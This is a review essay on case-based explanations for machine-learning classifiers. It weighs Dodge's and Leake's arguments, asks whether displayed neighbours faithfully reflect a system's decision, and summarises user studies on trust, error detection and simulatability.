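Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, conjectures that explaining a system by past cases is a bad idea unless the system uses k-nearest neighbours "or similar". Otherwise, he argues, the explanation implies that the classifier has a structure it lacks. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, answers each of Dodge's four reasons.

First, users seem to dislike case-based explanations. Dodge cites two studies, one of them his own, in which people rated these explanations as the least fair or appropriate of four styles. Leake replies that the studies concerned judgements of fairness, and that one of them used car insurance, where chance plays a large part in who has an accident. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar answers, so he expects it to do better for something like property valuation.

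Dodge's second reason is that distance means little. A step of the same length may reverse a decision near the boundary between two classes but not far from it. Leaving an attribute out of the data can also change which cases are nearest. Leake accepts both difficulties but considers them familiar problems of representation that designers have solved in many fields. He adds that a system can explain its similarity measure as well as its cases.

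The third reason is that cases are weak evidence for strong claims. In Dodge's earlier work on predicting reoffending, an explanation showed how many people with identical attributes had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those people had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision it was meant to support. Leake agrees that cases prove nothing, but says they can give some assurance about an outcome if the old cases are sound and similar problems have similar answers.

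Finally, Dodge objects that the developer must still have the training data and be allowed to show it. Removing names may not protect privacy, because a combination of attributes can identify a person. Leake answers this objection less fully. He calls for more research on privacy and notes that other kinds of explanation can also reveal confidential information, such as a company's trade secrets.

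Leake separates two properties that an explanation by cases may have. The search for cases may be *coupled* to the factors that the system used, and the explanation may include reasons why the cases are relevant. Leake thinks that cases with neither property can be enough to establish trust in an answer, but that establishing trust in the system requires a search coupled to it. He counts twin systems as coupled.

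This narrows the disagreement. Uncoupled cases can justify an answer without describing the model, just as debates over precedent can, and Dodge's charge that they mislead people applies when someone presents them as the model's reasons. His exception for systems similar to kNN should also cover deep nearest-neighbour classifiers and wrapper boxes, because they too compute the prediction from the cases they retrieve. The exception does not cover twin systems. It remains open whether their coupling is close enough to explain the network's process, because the agreement scores show only that the two systems reach the same labels.

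The guarantees and costs of the main approaches differ as follows:

| Approach | What it guarantees | What someone still has to measure | Cost in accuracy, storage or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on readable attributes | The listed neighbours cast the votes behind the prediction | Accuracy, and recall if the search is approximate | May be less accurate than a network; keeps the whole case base; reveals records |
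| kNN on a network's embeddings | The same for the vote, but not for why the cases count as similar | Accuracy, recall, and what the embedding responds to | Usually a small change in accuracy; stores an embedding for every case; reveals records |
| Post-hoc neighbours in hidden activations | The cases are the closest in that layer, if the search is exact | Agreement with the network, and the effect of retraining without the cases | No loss of accuracy; keeps the training data; reveals records |
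| Twin system | The cases are the closest by estimated contributions, if the search is exact | The same, plus the quality of the contribution estimates | No loss of accuracy; keeps the training data and contributions; reveals records |
| Influence function | The effect of a tiny change in a case's weight, if the formula's assumptions hold | How well the estimates match actual retraining | No loss of accuracy; needs the training data and heavy computation; reveals records if users see the cases |
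| LIME | A simple model fitted to the network's answers on the sampled inputs | Quality of fit, stability between runs, and realism of the samples | No loss of accuracy; runs the model many times; need not show records |
| SHAP | If computed exactly, scores that add up to the prediction's difference from a baseline | Error of the approximation, and the effect of the baseline | No loss of accuracy; often needs many runs and some background data; need not show records |

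## Do people understand from the cases what the system actually did?

Even if a bank lists exactly the records its program used, the applicant still has to guess which similarities mattered. Hüllermeier points out that a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation for the other. A user who too easily thinks of a reason for the similarity may be worse off, because the reason may be wrong and she has no cause to doubt it.

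### The zebra and the fence

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a zebra "fence". The paper's method traced the error to the blue background and the grass, which the network had learned to associate with fences. Suppose a program with the same fault classified photographs by a vote among the five nearest training images and displayed all five, each showing a fence. The list would be complete and accurate, but most people would probably compare the zebra's stripes with the fences' upright boards and conclude that the program had confused the two.

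The two readings explain this mistake equally well but lead to opposite predictions about other photographs:

| New photograph | If the program matched stripes | If it matched the background |
|---|---|---|
| A zebra on sand | "fence" | probably not "fence" |
| A brown horse on grass under a blue sky | probably not "fence" | "fence" |

A reader who thought the stripes mattered would predict both answers incorrectly. *Simulatability* is how well people can predict a system's answers to other inputs with the help of an explanation. Measuring it is the most direct test of whether they have understood what the system did.

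Kenny and colleagues try to prevent such misreadings by marking the parts of the images that matter. Their program finds the region of the new image that contributed most to the label, then searches the 50 nearest training images for the most similar region that also mattered in its own image. In their user study, the cases helped people judge how correct the ambiguous classifications were only when these regions were marked.

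However, the marks are themselves a post-hoc estimate. To test them, Kenny and colleagues covered the regions of the training images that their method rated important and trained the networks further. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, the source of the zebra, accuracy was 65.7% with the important regions covered and 68.4% with random regions covered, so the evidence that the marks show what the network relied on is much weaker there.

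### Cases chosen to convince

A designer may also choose cases for their effect on the reader. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, observed that the nearest neighbour may not be the best case to explain a prediction. They found that cases between the query and the *decision boundary*, where the predicted answer changes, are more convincing. For instance, to persuade a friend that he is too drunk to drive, it helps to mention someone of his build who drank less and still failed the breath test.

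Suppose a program predicts whether drinkers are over the legal limit from the units of alcohol they have had, by an equal vote of the three nearest cases. A new drinker has had 12 units:

| Units in the stored case | Breath test | Distance from 12 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under | 11 | none |
| 5 | under | 7 | none |
| 7 | over | 5 | displayed |
| 11 | over | 1 | voted |
| 14 | over | 2 | voted |
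| 15 | over | 3 | voted |

The program predicts "over", and its boundary lies at 6 units. To choose a case to display, it can use the simplest method in *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006). This method finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, the one at 5 units, and displays the "over" case most similar to it, the one at 7 units.

This case supports the prediction well, as a precedent does when it applies *a fortiori*, since if 7 units were too many, so are 12. But the case had no vote in the prediction. Correcting its record to "under" would leave the prediction the same, whereas correcting the records at 11 and 14 units would reverse it. The reader may also infer that the program classifies everyone who has had 7 units as over the limit, which is true with these six cases. If the case base also held someone who was under the limit at 4 units, the program would still make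 the same prediction for the drinker with 12 units and display the same case, but it would classify a new drinker with 7 units as under, by the votes of the cases at 4 and 5.

A short disclosure would make this explanation faithful: "The program based its prediction on the three closest drinkers, who had 11, 14 and 15 units and were all over the limit. Someone who had only 7 units was also over, but the program didn't use that record to make the prediction." The reader still sees the persuasive case and also learns which records to dispute.

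Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the cases shown as explanations may not faithfully reflect the classification, since the program classifies with some cases and explains with others. They consider the loss of fidelity minor and add that people found the explanations convincing. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it can't settle whether they are faithful. They also warn that wrongly recorded cases tend to lie near the boundary, so a method that selects cases from there is prone to showing them.

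The evidence that these cases persuade is mixed. In an early test, an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. Cummins and Bridge then asked 30 staff and students in their own department to compare pairs of cases chosen by four such methods, using records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs. Cases from the simplest automatic method beat those chosen with hand-made utility scores by 27 to 2. But the test did not compare these cases with the nearest neighbour. Every prediction in it was also correct, so it cannot show whether a well-chosen case would make people believe a wrong answer too.

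The advantage may depend on the subject. In a later study by Doyle and colleagues, people favoured the specially chosen cases for decisions about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, but not for blood alcohol. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, evaluated the bronchiolitis system in a clinic and found that its explanations made it more useful to practitioners. The explanations included a confidence estimate and text relating the case to the patient. Doyle's *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* reports that the text could also point out aspects of the case that made it unsuitable. This gives readers less room to invent a reason for the match, though finding the system useful doesn't show that a doctor understood it.

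### What people think of genuine neighbours

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) describes a case-based program that predicted blood alcohol, and compares explanations by cases with explanations by rules. People found the predictions significantly more convincing when they were explained by cases. The study did not measure what people had learned about the program.

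Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King* (2023), returned to the same subject with 110 recruits, 89 of whom completed all the trials correctly. Each participant saw 12 predictions about drinkers, about half of them wrong, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. The ratings covered whether it gave good information for assessing the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether the participant would trust the system's future decisions. There were four kinds of display:

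- the nearest neighbour alone
- the nearest neighbour with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest neighbour with the same comparison in words
- the nearest neighbour with the closest case that had the opposite outcome

These explanations were faithful about which case the system relied on. People generally rated them well, but gave the display with the opposite case the lowest ratings. Among users of the ordinary system, 54% rated the table as more informative than the opposite case and 23% rated it as less informative. The opposite case was arguably more revealing, though, because it helps a reader see how close a decision was, as the sixth record did for the bank's applicant.

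Some participants used versions of the system that asked questions one at a time to find the matching case, which made the retrieval more visible but had no significant effect on the ratings. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems that learn their similarity measure with a neural network, because people may not feel that a decision is poorly explained just because the measure is opaque. But if people are equally satisfied whether or not they know how the system found a case, they won't be able to tell from their satisfaction that they have misunderstood the match.

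Participants' ratings depended on whether the prediction was wrong, although nobody told them which predictions were wrong. Gates and colleagues think errors lowered the ratings but leave this for further study. About 90% of the participants had a background in science or technology, so other people might respond differently.

### Noticing the system's mistakes

An explanation can help people catch errors even if they don't understand the system. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 native English speakers and handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. A neural network classified the digits, and participants judged 36 of its answers, half of them wrong, using three training images for each. One group saw neighbours from a twin system, which searches by the network's estimated contributions.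 The other group saw images chosen because they resembled a typical example of the predicted digit.

| | Twin system's neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong answers (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right answers | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judgements that were accurate | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per item | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical examples made errors easier to spot but did not significantly change how helpful people found the explanations or how much they trusted the system. Both kinds of explanation were post hoc, and the typical examples have the weaker connection to the network's decision because the formula that ranks them compares training images with the average look of the predicted class and does not include the new image. Participants could see that the new digit looked unlike the examples, and a printed chart of Kannada digits might have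 helped them in the same way.

Neighbours can also make errors look more acceptable. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that, in an earlier twin-system study, people who saw neighbours judged a network's misreadings of ordinary digits as "less incorrect" than people who did not. That study had 184 participants, according to Gates and colleagues. Its explanations were post hoc too, and it measured people's opinion of the errors, not whether they knew the cause.

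*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, comparing ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps. GradCAM draws its map after a network has decided, whereas BagNet decides by adding up evidence from small regions of the image and then maps that evidence. Participants first judged single predictions about birds, each shown with its explanation. In a second task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct. They never saw the species' names, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

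| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct species chosen from four, when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever method explained them. They still valued explanations. For low-risk uses, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate, and for high-risk uses, 10.9% more accurate.

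These studies measured belief, error detection and preference, but they tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in simplified form. The ProtoPNet display left out the scores and weights, so participants could not recompute the decision. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, which had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and does not follow the models' classification process. This is a fair criticism of any conclusion about the full explanations, which people had found too much to follow.

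The HIVE studies also provide direct evidence that people's judgments of similarity differ from the programs' scores. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the new image. The correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was almost zero (0.06) for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. People will therefore often be wrong if they assume that the program based a displayed match on the resemblance they can see.

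### Predicting what the system will do

Few studies have tested whether cases help people predict what a system will do (simulatability). In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed people labelled images from two classes and asked whether a neural network would classify each one correctly. People predicted better when they also saw the image's nearest neighbours, measured by features from the network's lower layers. The neighbours were selected post hoc but using the network's own representation, so this is good evidence that such cases can carry some information about its behaviour. There were also signs that the neighbours changed people's own classifications of the images, so a system's measure of similarity can influence the reader's.

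HIVE included a similar test for the heat maps, but not for the prototypes. Participants saw maps for four species and chose which species the model had predicted. BagNet's maps are faithful by construction, and the model always predicts the species with the strongest map, so the maps are in principle enough to identify the prediction. Participants chose correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The four maps looked too alike for people to identify the strongest.

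*Why do These Match?* (2019) addressed the problem of the zebra and the fence more directly by asking users to guess which pair of images a model had judged the better match. A designer of a case-based system could use the same test to find out whether users know what the system treats as similar before they see its decisions.

### Were the disliked explanations unfaithful?

The least favourable results concern fairness. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how just people find automated decisions such as loan approvals and insurance quotes. One of the four explanation styles described a similar past customer. In the insurance example, this was Claire, aged 38, who drove 850 miles a month and had one accident in the following year. When participants compared several styles, they rated the case-based style lower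 than some others for appropriateness and fair process, and in the loan scenario also for whether the applicant deserved the decision. When they saw only one style, differences between scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation.

Dodge and his co-authors explained reoffending predictions by counting people with identical attributes, and found the same low ranking for these explanations. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 others, little more than half of whom had reoffended.

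A defender of case-based systems can object that neither experiment tested a faithful explanation. The classifier in Dodge's study did not decide by counting matching people. Dodge and his co-authors also stressed that, unlike Binns and colleagues, they used the output of a real model, so in the Binns study there was probably no computation that Claire's record could have explained faithfully.

The objection is partly right, because some of Dodge's explanations contradicted the prediction, which can't happen if a program decides by an equal vote and displays all the voters. But participants couldn't tell whether an explanation was faithful, so unfaithfulness could lower their ratings only through something they could see in the text. The complaint about the 22 people was that the evidence was thin, and a truthful report of a 3-to-2 vote would draw the same complaint. The good ratings in Gates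 and colleagues' study don't settle the question either, because participants compared displays of cases only with each other and never judged fairness.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) compared explanations by rules and by examples, and found that rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both styles persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance. The researchers attribute this to both styles describing a single decision but not the reasons behind it. A faithful list of neighbours has the same limitation.

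To find out how much faithfulness matters to readers, researchers would have to show two groups the same answers with the same neighbours as explanations. One group's answers would come from a program that decides by the neighbours' votes, and the other's from an opaque network that doesn't. Each group would then predict its own system's answers after a change to the input or to a stored label. If correcting a label reverses the voting program's answer but not the network's, the readers' predictions would show whether they knew which kind of system they had.
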